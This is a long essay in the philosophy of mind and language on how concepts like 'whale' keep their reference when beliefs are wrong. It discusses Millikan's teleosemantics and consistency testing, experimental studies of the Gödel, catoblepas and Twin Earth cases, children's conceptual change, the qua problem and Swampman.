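For Millikan, recognising the word "whale" in other people's sentences is a way of recognising whales, and a person can start with no other way. She tells her readers that she has just given them a concept of African dormice. They now have a word under which they can collect information, and they know from it to expect the sort of facts that hold of animals. They will get better at recognising dormice if they learn more, but Millikan denies that there is some point at which they suddenly acquire a real concept.

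This helps to explain why Joan learned about a whale, and not about a page or a picture. If the book contained a false sentence about gills, she was misinformed about whales. Millikan compares false sentences to the way an oar looks bent in water, which is a misleading appearance of the oar and not an accurate appearance of something else.

Burge and Putnam also give other speakers an important role, but their accounts need experts who are especially good at identifying the thing. Papineau and Shea explain that Millikan's account doesn't. The thing itself only has to have had the right kind of influence on how the concept formed, so somebody must once have met a whale. Learning a word doesn't guarantee a clear concept. Millikan says that words help children to separate things they have confused, as long as the people they learn from have adequate concepts. If everyone who taught Joan the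 word had confused whales with whale sharks, she would probably have inherited the confusion.

### Testing concepts for consistency

If people can be wrong about what they are tracking, it would be useful to have some way of finding out. Millikan proposed one in 1984. As Shea explains in *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts* (2023), she thinks that people have a mechanism that compares their judgements and responds to contradictions by changing how they use the concepts involved. The process is automatic, and a person doesn't have to think about her own thoughts. It has four steps:

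1. The person applies a concept by two different routes, such as sight and what someone tells her.
2. The mechanism compares the resulting judgements.
3. It detects a contradiction if one judgement is the negation of the other, or if they ascribe properties that she takes to exclude each other, such as being tall and being short.
4. She becomes less inclined to apply the concepts by those routes. If a concept keeps producing contradictions, she may stop using it.

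Suppose that Joan, at ten, recognises whales by their size and by what other people call them. At an aquarium she sees a huge animal and judges that it is a whale. The keeper tells her that it is a whale shark, which is not a whale. She now has two contradictory judgements, but she can't tell from the contradiction alone what went wrong. Size may be a poor guide to whales, the keeper may be mistaken, or he may have been pointing at a different tank. If Joan trusts the keeper and knows which animal he meant, she will rely less on size. Perhaps she will start to look for blowholes, and what she sees will then usually agree with what people tell her. The test has changed her conception of whales while helping her concept do the same job as before, which is to track whales.

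In other cases the concept should be divided. Shea imagines someone who thinks that an actor and a musician, both called John Baker, are the same man. The songs are sensitive and political, but in interviews Baker is loud and has no interest in politics. The contradictions arise only when she combines what she learned from the songs with what she learned from the interviews, which suggests that there are two John Bakers. In her 2000 book, Millikan added tests for the other kinds of failure. A concept may be empty if there are very few ways of applying it. Two concepts may be redundant if a person applies them on the basis of the same properties and never finds a difference between the things they apply to.

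The source of a contradiction is often harder to find than this. Shea describes someone who measures the boiling point of a clear liquid and concludes that it is ethanol. It is really methanol, and her thermometer reads too high. Her concept of ethanol is fine, but she measured the temperature wrongly. Because so much of our thinking relies on inferences like this, Shea suspects that a single test often involves more concepts than Millikan supposed.

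Philosophers have usually treated contradictions as a sign that some belief is false. Millikan thought they are also a sign that a concept has been tracking more than one thing. When several independent ways of recognising a thing agree, the best explanation is often that they are all detecting a real thing with stable properties. The abstract of her 2017 chapter *How Unicepts Get Their Referents* describes such agreement as a confirming signal and contradiction as an error signal. But agreement doesn't show which thing a person is tracking. If Joan had learned the word "whale" from people who used it only for whale sharks, and had met only whale sharks, her judgements would have agreed just as well.

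### Does the test help fix what concepts are about?

Millikan also used consistency testing to explain how some concepts get their content. On her theory, a representation gets its content from its consumer, the system that uses it. The consumer of a bee's dance is easy to identify. The consumer of a concept like monotremes (egg-laying mammals) is harder to identify, because most people who have read about monotremes have never acted on what they learned. Millikan proposed that the consumer of such a concept is the consistency tester. The concept would then be about monotremes because the tester works in its Normal way only when the person applies the concept to them. She gave three reasons for testing concepts in thought as well as in action: acting on a confused concept can be dangerous, an action depends on so many beliefs that it is hard to tell which one made it fail, and people acquire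 far too many concepts to try them all out.

The philosopher Robert Rupert objected in 1999 that this is circular. As Shea reports the objection, two judgements can be consistent or inconsistent only if they already have contents, so the tester's past successes in checking for consistency can't have given the judgements their contents.

Shea replies that we can describe the consistency tester without mentioning content. It detects when the same mental symbol occurs twice and when one judgement has the form of another's negation. These are facts about vehicles. A computer program could compare two strings of symbols in this way even if neither meant anything. This answers the objection that Millikan has failed to say what a consistency tester is.

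This doesn't fully answer the objection to Millikan's theory of content. Shea says that in teleosemantics, the successes that give a representation its content always also make it correct. But we can say what success is for bees without mentioning content: they find nectar. If success for the tester is only that judgements agree, it is much less clear how that agreement could make a concept about monotremes. Millikan holds, however, that people test some concepts directly in action. Those concepts could get their contents first, and the tester could then check new concepts against them.

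Shea credits a similar suggestion to Manolo Martínez. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Productivity* (2011) mainly criticises Millikan's use of mapping rules to explain how people can think indefinitely many thoughts. According to Shea, Martínez also argued that nothing settles whether a mechanism tests for consistency in general or only for consistency among judgements about things with which the thinker has some causal contact. If only the second, it is hard to see how the mechanism could give content to thoughts about things beyond anyone's reach, such as events in galaxies too distant for us ever to observe. Shea accepts that this is a legitimate worry about content but thinks it does not affect the psychological hypothesis, because the mechanism would perform the same operations on symbols either way.

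He also doubts that internal comparisons alone can narrow down the referent enough, a problem that other parts of Millikan's theory would have to solve. Peter Godfrey-Smith has pointed out that her general theory of content doesn't need consistency testers, because concepts could get their contents by guiding behaviour. So if psychologists found that people have no consistency testers, Millikan would lose her explanation of how concepts like that of monotremes get their contents, but she could keep teleosemantics.

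### The evidence for consistency testing

Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on confidence. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people deciding between two answers call several considerations to mind, choose the answer these favour, and are more confident the more the considerations agree.

Koriat's theory grew out of an odd result from 1975, when he asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know with their English translations, for example to say whether "tuun" and "luk" meant "deep" and "shallow" or the reverse. They were right 53.6 per cent of the time when they said they were guessing wildly, and 65.9 per cent of the time when they thought they were reasonably likely to be right. It was hard to see how they could tell when they were likely to be right. In a second study, Koriat deliberately included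 many pairs for which most people would choose the wrong match, and for those pairs people were more confident when they were wrong. People were more confident when they gave the answer most people chose, and their confidence had seemed to depend on being right only because most people had usually been right. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern when people compared things they could see.

Shea also reports that when people are asked the same question several times, they are more confident of the answers they give consistently. This holds for general knowledge, social beliefs and attitudes as well as for perception. A later paper, *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, argues that confidence monitors how likely a person is to make the same choice again, and tracks accuracy only indirectly.

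These results suggest that people are sensitive to whether their own judgements agree. They also show the limits of this sensitivity, since a person can be consistently and confidently wrong. But Koriat studied confidence in answers, and someone who becomes less sure that an animal in a tank is a whale may go on recognising whales the same way.

Shea finds some support for Millikan elsewhere. Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people who notice a contradiction between what they hear and what they already believe come to distrust one of the sources. When a trick question has an obvious answer that conflicts with the correct one, people also report a weaker "feeling of rightness" about their answer and spend longer reconsidering it. Brain recordings show responses to unexpected categories, although these responses seem to come in degrees and to involve much more than contradictions. But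 people can be surprisingly tolerant of inconsistency between judgements they make in different contexts. Shea thinks this fits Millikan's proposal, because the mechanism is supposed to compare only what a person is thinking at the time. A confusion could therefore last for years if the conflicting judgements never came up together.

There is much less evidence about what happens afterwards, which matters most for Millikan. If contradictions only lower people's confidence in particular beliefs, they don't select between ways of applying a concept. Shea and his colleagues found that people prefer to draw inferences with concepts they are more confident in, but did not test whether contradictions reduce that confidence. In studies where people learned new categories, some chose to spend more time on the ones they thought they knew worst, and others on the ones they thought they knew best.

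Shea suggests a more direct test of the claim. Researchers would find out which cues a person relies on to apply a concept, then give her evidence that invites a contradictory judgement. If Millikan is right, she should later rely on those cues less. As far as Shea knew in 2023, nobody had tested this directly, and in his 2025 commentary he still described the mechanism as plausible but "little-investigated".

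## What experiments show about reference when beliefs differ or change

Researchers cannot directly observe what Joan's concept refers to, so they have asked adults what a word refers to in an invented story, or looked at how those adults use the word afterwards. They have also studied how children sort and reason about animals as the children learn more. Much of the work with adults began as a test of Kripke's and Putnam's examples.

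### The Gödel case in two countries

Kripke expected people to agree that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel if Schmidt had proved the theorem. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues suspected that not everyone would, because psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to group things by similarity and Westerners pay more attention to causes. They gave four short stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. In one story, John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the proof or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit.

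Each answer that agreed with Kripke scored one point. On the two stories of this type, the Western students averaged 1.13 points out of two and the Hong Kong students 0.63. The other two stories followed Kripke's Jonah example, in which the information attached to a name changes over time until it fits nobody. This is closer to what happened to Joan. The groups hardly differed on these stories. The Western students averaged 1.23 and the Hong Kong students 1.32, so most answers in both groups favoured the original bearer of the name. But Machery and colleagues point out that the students may have answered this way only because they were reluctant to say that someone was talking about nobody.

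Critics objected to the wording of the Gödel question. "Talking about" could mean the person John has in mind or the person the name refers to, a distinction Kripke drew with the example of the man raking leaves. The question also leaves unclear whose point of view readers should take, since John thinks that Gödel and the discoverer are the same man and only the narrator knows that they are different. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood therefore asked readers whom they themselves would take John to be talking about.

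Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants. The table shows their estimates of how often people's answers agreed with Kripke.

| Questions included | Westerners | East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| All stories and wordings | 58% | 50% |
| Gödel-type stories in the original design | 55% | 36% |
| Gödel-type stories with the clarified wording | 66% | 39% |

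The difference between the groups on the Gödel stories is therefore probably real and not just a result of the ambiguous wording. But only six of the questions used the clarified wording, and results varied a great deal between studies for reasons that van Dongen and colleagues could not consistently identify. The disagreement within each group is at least as striking. Over a third of Westerners gave the descriptivist answer in most versions, and it would be strange to conclude that "Gödel" refers to one man when those people use it and to another when their neighbours do.

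### From opinions about names to the use of names

Michael Devitt and Genoveva Martí think the surveys should not have asked people for their opinions about how names refer, because someone can use names well without having a correct opinion about this. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, therefore tested how people use names. In one of their stories, people in Hong Kong have heard only that a man called Tsu Ch'ung Chih first determined the exact times of the solstices, but he had stolen the discovery from another astronomer. Of the 31 people who judged the statement that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar, 81 per cent called it true. They were using the name for the thief, although the description fitted his victim. Devitt and Porot concluded that their results count decisively against classical description theories.

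In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja doubt that such stories test theories of reference at all, because a story that has just described a man as a thief prompts readers to repeat that description. To check, they replaced the names with words for tools and games, which seem to apply to whatever does a certain job or follows certain rules. In one version, people in Hong Kong believe that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments they have heard about measure the spectrum of light.

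In one study, 1,193 British adults each read a single story. Of those who read the original Gödel story, 74 per cent gave the answer that agrees with Kripke, compared with 49 per cent for a story about a tool and 31 per cent for one about a game. For ten of the twelve tool and game stories tested, a clear majority gave the supposedly causal-historical answer. In another experiment, most people accepted a new tool or game as the same kind if it fitted the old description, even when it was made differently. This suggests that participants did not think such words refer by way of a hidden structure shared with earlier samples.

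Toorman and Haukioja conclude that answers to these stories never measured what researchers thought they measured. That may be too strong for the Gödel story, where names and games produced very different results. But their control weakens the positive case for Kripke's theory, because a causal chain can't explain many of the same answers about tools. It also raises a problem for Devitt and Porot's case against descriptivism, because readers of Devitt and Porot's story had a description that fitted the thief, "the man who stole the discovery".

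### When a whole community was wrong about an animal

Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, used a story much like Joan's, except that a community makes the mistakes. Medieval researchers describe an animal they call "catoblepas", with a head too heavy to lift, scales on its back and poisonous breath. Historians later discover that the researchers had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. If the word referred to whatever fitted the description, catoblepas never existed, but if it referred to the animals the researchers had observed, catoblepas are wildebeest and still live in Africa.

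Devitt and Porter, who hoped to vindicate the causal-historical theory, asked 80 people what textbooks should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 who gave a clear answer, 30 treated them as real animals and 23 said or implied that they had never existed. When other participants only had to judge a single statement true or false, most agreed with whichever one they were given. Of 38 people, 34 agreed that catoblepas were real animals that medieval writers had described falsely, and 33 of another 40 agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. When 62 people saw both statements, half contradicted themselves.

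Devitt and Porter think the "catoblepas" test was faulty, because the participants had only just met the word and were not yet competent with it. This seems right. The alternative, that the word has two meanings, fits poorly with people's confidence in their answers, and those who contradicted themselves did not explain that they had used the word in two ways. But people can also give inconsistent answers about familiar words. Devitt and Porter describe a 1996 study in which Nick Braisby and colleagues asked about Putnam's robot cats. Only 58 per cent of responses in one experiment and 76 per cent in another fitted Putnam's view, and a significant number of people contradicted themselves about whether a robot called Tibby was a cat.

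### Does "water" have two senses?

Putnam thought it clear that XYZ is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, let people give a more complicated answer. They recruited 600 people to read stories about water, gold and tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed both comprehension questions. Among those who read about a liquid superficially just like water, 25 per cent said it was not water and 21 per cent said it was. The other 54 per cent chose a statement that there is a sense in which it is water, but also a sense in which it is ultimately "not truly water at all". When the liquid didn't look like water and wasn't drinkable, 81 per cent said simply that it wasn't water.

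In a second experiment, people rated the two halves of that statement separately on a seven-point scale. They agreed slightly with both, with averages of 4.7 and 4.4 against a midpoint of 4. Context also affected people's judgments. In a study of 456 people, participants were more willing to count a look-alike as the real thing when the question concerned a town's regulations than when it concerned supplies for a university science test. Context had the same effect when 193 graduate students judged whether genetically modified fish were salmon.

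Tobia and colleagues take this as some evidence that people have two sets of criteria for a natural kind, one based on superficial properties and the other on deeper causes. They don't claim to have settled what the words mean, and they note that people might also say a five-foot-eleven man is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, although "tall" doesn't have two meanings. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon go further in *Ambiguous Reference* and argue that a kind term can take either a causal-historical or a descriptivist reading, depending on the conversation.

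There is some evidence against the view that people switch between two meanings. Devitt and Porter report that when an earlier experiment let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", only 17 per cent did. In the three experiments of *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), people took both appearance and underlying nature into account, and their judgements varied by degrees with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. They seem to have been weighing the two considerations together.

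If "whale" did have two readings, the question about Joan would have two answers. Her early belief about gills might be true of whatever fitted her description and false of the animals her community called whales. But at six, Joan had no reason to intend one reading over the other. Nichols and colleagues admit that speakers usually have no such reason, because in ordinary cases both readings pick out the same things.

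### Raccoons, skunks and sharks

Many psychologists think that people are essentialists about natural kinds. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2018) describe this as the belief that a thing stays a member of its kind even if its accidental properties change a great deal. De Cruz (2010), in *Essentialist animals*, traces the earliest experimental evidence of this belief in children to Frank Keil.

Keil told children from kindergarten to fourth grade about doctors who dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it. The result looked like a skunk. Most of the youngest children said that it was now a skunk, and most of the oldest said that it was still a raccoon. Even the youngest thought there were limits, and would not accept that a porcupine could become a cactus. Children of all ages agreed that someone could turn a coffeepot into a bird feeder. According to Toorman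 and Haukioja, adults also treat artefacts differently from natural kinds, as researchers found in a 2023 experiment with 600 participants, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?*

In the raccoon story the animal itself changes, whereas only Joan's information about whales changed. Keil also told stories in which scientists discover that animals that look like horses have the insides, parents and offspring of cows. The younger children mostly called them horses and the older ones cows. A descriptivist can say that the description children associate with "cow" has changed from looks to insides and parents, while an externalist can say that children have learned a better way to tell which animals are cows. The experiment shows how children of different ages decide what to call a cow, and both sides accept that this changes with age.

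Millikan admired this research but thought that learning what unites a kind need not change the extension of a child's concept. The older children's answers also don't show where everyone's development naturally ends. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023), in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, ran three studies with 1,723 people, the first in ten countries, and found that essentialist judgements about kinds varied with culture and were easy to shift.

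In 1986, Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman studied what young children do when a thing's name conflicts with its appearance. In one example, a four-year-old learns that a tropical fish breathes under water and that a dolphin comes up for air. She then sees a shark that looks much more like the dolphin, but the experimenter calls it a fish. The children relied on the name rather than the appearance about two thirds of the time, but not for properties such as weight, which vary among members of a kind. These results fit Millikan's account of what concepts and words are for.

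Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues offer a simpler explanation: young children treat hearing the same word for two things as one more similarity between them. Even if Gelman and Markman are right, a causal descriptivist could say that the children take a fish to be whatever adults call a fish. The experiment counts more clearly against the view that a child's concept is only a list of visible features.

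### Children's concepts of life, weight and matter

Susan Carey argued in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) that children form a new concept of a living thing as well as adding to their beliefs about living things. Young children often deny that plants are alive. Carey taught children about an unfamiliar internal organ and asked what else had it. Four-year-olds who learned that people had the organ tended to attribute it to other animals according to how closely they resembled people, but four-year-olds were much less willing to generalise from dogs. Ten-year-olds generalised from both people and dogs. Carey concluded that the younger children understood animals by comparing them with people, and that the older ones had a new concept of a living thing that included both animals and plants.

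Carey, Carol Smith and Marianne Wiser also argued that children split one concept into two, weight and density. They asked children to compare objects made of different metals, sometimes for weight and sometimes for the heaviness of the material. Younger children tended to mix up the two questions. They might say that a large aluminium block was made of a heavier material than a small steel one because the block weighed more. Carey also found that many young children say a tiny piece of polystyrene weighs nothing, though they accept that it is a piece of stuff, whereas an adult who knows some physics thinks any piece of matter weighs something.

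Each of these early judgements has at least three possible interpretations:

| What the child says | The referent changed | Concepts merged or split | The conception improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants aren't alive | "Alive" applied only to animals, so this was true | Separate concepts of animals and plants later merged | "Alive" applied to plants all along, so this was false |
| The big aluminium block is made of heavier stuff | "Heavier stuff" meant whatever weighed more, so this was true | One concept covered both weight and density | The child was thinking of density and was wrong |
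| A crumb of polystyrene weighs nothing | "Weighs" meant "feels heavy", so this was true | One concept covered both felt heaviness and weight | The child was thinking of weight and was wrong |

Carey favours the middle column for weight and density, and thinks that no adult concept exactly matches the child's. This doesn't commit her to saying that children and adults refer to entirely different things, because the two-factor theory she defends in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) allows a concept's role to change without its referent changing.

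Millikan could accept that the child's concept of weight later splits in two, since she would call a concept that mixes weight and density equivocal. She disagrees with Carey more about the importance of theories. Carey sees the child's concept as part of a different way of understanding the world, while Millikan holds that a person must be able to think of a thing before having a theory about it.

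Millikan also suggests a way to tell what someone is tracking. A student who dissects a frog called Kermit may be learning about Kermit or about frogs, depending on whether she will apply what she learns only to Kermit or to other frogs too. By this test, Carey's questions about the organ are good evidence of what a child is tracking. A child who extends new facts to other animals but never to plants is collecting information about animals. But she learned the word "alive" from adults who apply it to plants, which also matters on Millikan's account. So "alive" may well be equivocal for this child, and there may be no definite answer to whether she was wrong about plants.

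Carey's work with infants fits Millikan's account more easily. Fei Xu and Carey found that ten-month-olds were not surprised when a yellow rubber duck apparently turned into a white foam ball, although twelve-month-olds were. But the younger infants were surprised when one object they were following apparently became two. They seemed to keep track of an object without expecting it to keep its colour or shape. Millikan suggests that this would help them find out which properties usually last. However, these infants followed an object only briefly, whereas Joan has to keep track of whales for years, mostly through words and pictures.

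### What would count against each view

The studies of adults are evidence about ordinary practice, such as whether people keep a word when they discover they were wrong about what it names. They are less direct evidence about thoughts, because people can be mistaken about what they are thinking of. Teleosemanticists deny that people's judgements about reference settle what a thought refers to. In her 1989 paper on proper functions, Millikan compared her definition of "proper function" to the statement that water is H₂O, which chemists did not reach by asking speakers what they meant by "water".

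Descriptivism about names would face a problem if people learned that everything they believed about someone was false, had no other description to rely on, and still used his name for him. This is hard to test with a story, because any story that explains the mistake supplies a new description. A causal-historical theory would face a problem if competent speakers who knew the history of a familiar word usually said that its referent had never existed because the old description was false. Nearly half of the clear written answers about catoblepas were of this kind, but the word was new to the people who gave them.

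Burge's example would be much less convincing if people with mistaken ideas about arthritis usually told their doctors that they had always meant something else by the word. Fodor's theory would fail if a person clearly mistook whale sharks for whales, but would still have thought "whale" when she saw a whale shark even if whales could no longer make her think it.

Evidence about how people learn is relevant to Millikan's account. Suppose researchers taught people several facts about an unfamiliar animal, then corrected an important one. If people routinely discarded everything and started again, it would be hard to maintain that they had one lasting ability to keep track of the animal. If they kept the other facts and changed only how they recognised the animal, Millikan's description of their psychology would be more plausible, but a descriptivist could still say that those facts fixed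 the referent.

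## Whether a determinate referent needs help from stored information

Suppose Joan gets her concept of cats by stroking her neighbour's cat. She has also met a mammal, an animal and something soft and orange, and strictly speaking she has touched only the cat's surface. What makes her concept apply to the animal as a cat and not as a mammal? Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made this question well known as the qua problem ("qua" is Latin for "as"). If neither causes nor functions determine which of these candidates her concept refers to, perhaps something Joan has in mind must do so, and descriptivists would be partly right.

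### Why causes leave several candidates

In *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, Papic (2024) explains that the qua problem arises at three points. When someone points at a cat and introduces a word, her contact with the cat doesn't settle whether she is naming an individual or a kind. If it is an individual, it could be the whole cat, the cat without its hair or the cat at that moment. If it is a kind, it could be any of those the cat belongs to. Devitt and Sterelny concluded that the speaker must think of the thing under some general heading, such as "animal". The heading can fit many other things too, because contact with the cat settles which of them the word refers to.

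Max Deutsch argued that causal theorists don't need to make this concession. If hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the beaker breaks because the liquid is hot and not because it is acidic. Similarly, suppose Adam comes across a strange, loud creature and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". Deutsch holds that he says this because the creature is an elephant and not because it is loud, so the word refers to elephants.

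Papic replies that an effect usually depends on many properties. Cold acid would not have broken the beaker, but the acid might not have broken a thicker beaker either. Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, yet "elephant" doesn't mean a large thing near Adam. His intentions also matter. If he had planned to call the next animal he met an elephant, he would have given the name even to a mouse. Papic suggests that if intentions are among the causes anyway, we might as well let their content help fix the referent, as Devitt and Sterelny do.

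A causal theorist could instead look for the property that explains most of the others, which Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau call "super-explanatory". Being a cat explains the animal's whiskers, its claws and how it hunts, while being a mammal explains much less. This may rule out mammals, but it can also make the referent too narrow. If the neighbour's cat is a Persian, being a Persian explains nearly everything that being a cat explains, and also explains the flat face and long coat. Joan's concept would then apply only to Persians.

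### Why functions leave several candidates

Martínez argues in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that functions have the same problem. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a simple detector in his brain. The detector switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and makes him eat it. For generations most such things have been peaches, and the detector spread because peaches nourished his ancestors. Its function could be to detect peaches or to detect orange round things.

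Suppose his ancestors ate 100 round orange things. Ninety were peaches, each providing five units of benefit, and ten were inedible, each doing one unit of harm.

| What we say the detector is for | Correct detections | False alarms | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaches | 90, worth 450 | 10, costing 10 | 440 |
| Orange round things | 100, worth 440 | none | 440 |

The totals match because both rows cover the same meals and differ only in which ones count as mistakes. If the detector spread because of the total, its success doesn't favour either description. Other candidates include patterns of light on the retina, which the detector also responds to, and food that is free of poison and good for digestion, since the detector helped Democritus's ancestors only when they ate such food.

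Millikan rules out patterns of light as the referent by asking what the consumer of a representation needs, as she does for the frog. Karen Neander objected that this makes the referent too specific. A male hoverfly darts after any shadow of a certain shape and speed, but this helps him reproduce only if the shadow comes from a fertile female who will live long enough to breed. Millikan answered that the male's eyes pick up no information about fertility. If we already know that the thing is a female, the detector's firing doesn't make it more likely that she is fertile.

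Martínez thinks the detector does carry information about fertile females, because most females are fertile. Suppose that one passing speck in a hundred is a female, nine in ten females are fertile, and females cause eight in ten firings. A firing then raises the chance of a fertile female from 0.9 per cent to 72 per cent. Millikan could insist on her narrower comparison, but it seems to exclude too much, because it would also imply that the detector carries no information about females. Once we know that the shadow has the right shape and speed, the firing doesn't make a female any more likely.

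### Real kinds and the questions a learner asks

Millikan's fuller answer starts from the world rather than the detector. As with other substances, the members of what she calls a real kind are alike for a reason, so what we learn about one can be applied to others. Her *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) divides these kinds into two main groups. Water is an eternal kind, whose samples share an inner structure. Dogs, chairs and performances of *The Rite of Spring* are historical kinds, whose members are alike largely because they descend from earlier members or were copied from them. They needn't all share any one property, and no gene, for example, is common to all dogs. Soft orange things are not a real kind, so they are not candidates for the referent.

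Martínez also relies on kinds. He thinks trying to choose one property from the list of candidates was a mistake. Being orange, being round and being nutritious go together in Democritus's surroundings because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. These properties and the process that keeps them together make up the kind peach, which is what the detector represents. Fertility could then be something female hoverflies usually have, without being required for the detector to be correct.

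Requiring a referent to be a real kind rules out many candidates, but cats, mammals and animals are all real kinds. Millikan accepts in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, her reply to the commentators on her 1998 article, that there are far more real kinds than anyone has ideas of, and that they overlap in every direction. Susan, for example, may be a mother, a professor and a diabetic, and these kinds don't fit into a single hierarchy.

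To choose among them, a learner needs some idea of what she can find out. It makes sense to ask about your mother's height but not gold's, and about gold's melting point but not that of chairs in general. Millikan uses the term "substance template" for a set of questions that makes sense for a whole group of things. Every chemical element has an atomic number and an electrical conductivity, so a chemist knows what to ask about a new element before she knows the answers. Every animal species has some way of moving and some arrangement of internal organs, and carefully examining one member often reveals both for the whole species.

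The category of animals is useful mainly as a template, because there is little to learn about animals as such. The category of cats also provides a template for individual cats, so Joan can ask what colour this cat is and expect the answer to be the same tomorrow.

Templates explain how Joan might start to collect information about a species. On Millikan's view, whether she is collecting it about cats or about mammals depends on what explains the successes of her way of learning. Suppose she finds that the neighbour's cat purrs and chases mice, and correctly expects the same of the next cat she meets. She is right because both are cats. The fact that both are mammals doesn't explain her success, since most mammals don't purr. Neither does the fact that the first cat was a Persian, if the second is a tabby.

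This seems the best answer to the qua problem, but it works only if Joan has learned enough. If she knew only that the animal had fur and had drunk its mother's milk, the fact that it was a mammal would explain her successes equally well. Millikan accepts that some contents are vague. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she doubts that there is any principled way to decide whether a frog's signal is about a fly, food or certain proteins.

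Millikan thinks this sort of vagueness is local. Under the holism she attributes to W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, we can always reinterpret one concept if we adjust related concepts to match. For Millikan, vagueness about the frog's signal comes from its history and doesn't spread. So Joan's concept of cats could be vague at first while her concept of her mother was perfectly definite.

### Musical genres and shades of colour

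In his 2025 commentary, Shea agreed that real kinds help to make reference determinate, but doubted that they could do so for everything people think about, such as a short-lived musical genre or a particular shade of colour. He thought that Millikan might appeal to mechanisms that set a target for each unicept, but warned that this could reintroduce some descriptivism.

Millikan replied that a genre is a real kind. Many of its pieces share a number of properties because some musical features go well together and composers learn from one another. This is convincing even if the genre lasts only one summer, since its pieces form a historical kind just as chairs do. But a short-lived genre usually belongs to a larger one. If a listener has heard only six songs, what she has learned may hold equally well for both genres, so it may not be definite which one she is thinking of.

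Millikan replied only that colours are properties and not real kinds, which concedes that real kinds can't explain how someone thinks of one exact shade. In her earlier reply to commentators, she had pointed out that people can learn things about white, such as that it shows dirt and stays cool in sunlight. But almost anything Joan learns about one shade of blue is also true of the next, so we can't tell from her successes as a learner which shade she has in mind. Perhaps we could tell from the function of her colour vision, if colour vision evolved to recognise the same shade in different lights. That would explain how she thinks of shades she can tell apart by eye, but probably not how she thinks of one she knows only as "the blue of the old school uniform".

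That description picks out whichever shade fits it, as a descriptivist would expect. But Shea's warning doesn't apply to every way of setting a target. A duckling has a tracker whose target is its mother, but it has no description of her. We return to descriptivism only if the thinker's own information sets the target.

### Information about the category

Devitt and Sterelny require information about the referent's category. The belief that whales are a species of animal can't pick out whales, because it is true of every species. Joan's more specific early belief, that whales were enormous fish with gills, would pick out whale sharks if reference depended on fit. Someone can accept that Joan needed to take whales for a species of animal and still hold that her history determined which species she was thinking of. Descriptivists would then be right that stored information helps determine reference,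 but wrong about Joan's case.

The same applies to individuals. Gareth Evans described a man who had once looked at a shiny steel ball. Millikan argues that whether the man could think of that ball depends on whether his cognitive systems produced his thought to go with other thoughts of that very ball, not on whether he could recognise it again. In Evans's description, the man also understood at the time that he was looking at an individual ball. This information helps explain why he was not thinking about steel, but it doesn't distinguish his ball from any other.

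People can often change how they categorize something and still be thinking about the same thing. Naturalists once took corals for plants and later found that they were animals. When Joan stopped thinking of whales as fish, she kept most of her template, since she could still ask how they breathe and what they eat.

Putnam's robot cats are a harder case, because the template for animals would be wrong too. If "cat" refers only when its users are right to think of cats as animals, then discovering that cats were robots would show that there had never been any cats. Amie Thomasson describes ornithologists who see what they take to be a new kind of sparrow in Florida and name it the "Key sparrow". The birds turn out to be mechanical fakes. She thinks we would say that there are no Key sparrows, but others think that the name refers to the fakes.

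Millikan says that nobody can have a concept of a substance without grasping a rough template for it, a sense of what to generalise about it. She also counts this sense as part of a person's conception, and holds that conceptions don't fix extensions. These claims are compatible if a person always needs some template but can replace the one she has. If all cats had come from one Martian factory, they would still be alike for a reason, and most of what we had learned about them, such as that they purr, would still be true. We could ask about their manufacture instead of their ancestors and still be learning about the same things.

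A wrong template probably does more damage when a concept is first formed. If Joan took an upturned boat for a new species and gave the species a name, she would have learned nothing that held for any kind of animal. Her concept of the species might be empty, although she could still think about the shape she had seen. The ornithologists' case falls in between, because the fakes share a maker and a design, and what the ornithologists learned from one fake might hold for the rest.

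Another question is where the category information gets its content. If Joan needs a concept of animals before she can have one of cats, she may need a more general concept before she can have one of animals, and so on. Millikan can stop the regress because using a template doesn't require a belief that one could put into words. In *With Enemies Like These*, she suggests that infants can recognise animals as animals without collecting any information about animals in general. A child who expects the next cat to eat the same food as this one, but not to be the same colour, is already using the template.

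### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate is usually called Swampman. Suppose the lightning duplicates Joan when she is twelve. The duplicate would say that whales suckle their young, and at the aquarium she would look for a blowhole. She would have all the information Joan has stored, but no ancestors and no past, so she would never have read or heard about whales. If she is nevertheless thinking about whales, reference doesn't require a history of learning or evolution.

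On the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Neander, a physical duplicate of a person that formed by chance, with no history, isn't thinking about anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) reports that many philosophers find this incredible, although Davidson accepted that his own duplicate would have no thoughts. Lalor adds that by 1994 Fodor thought a creature's internal state and present surroundings were enough for content, whatever its history.

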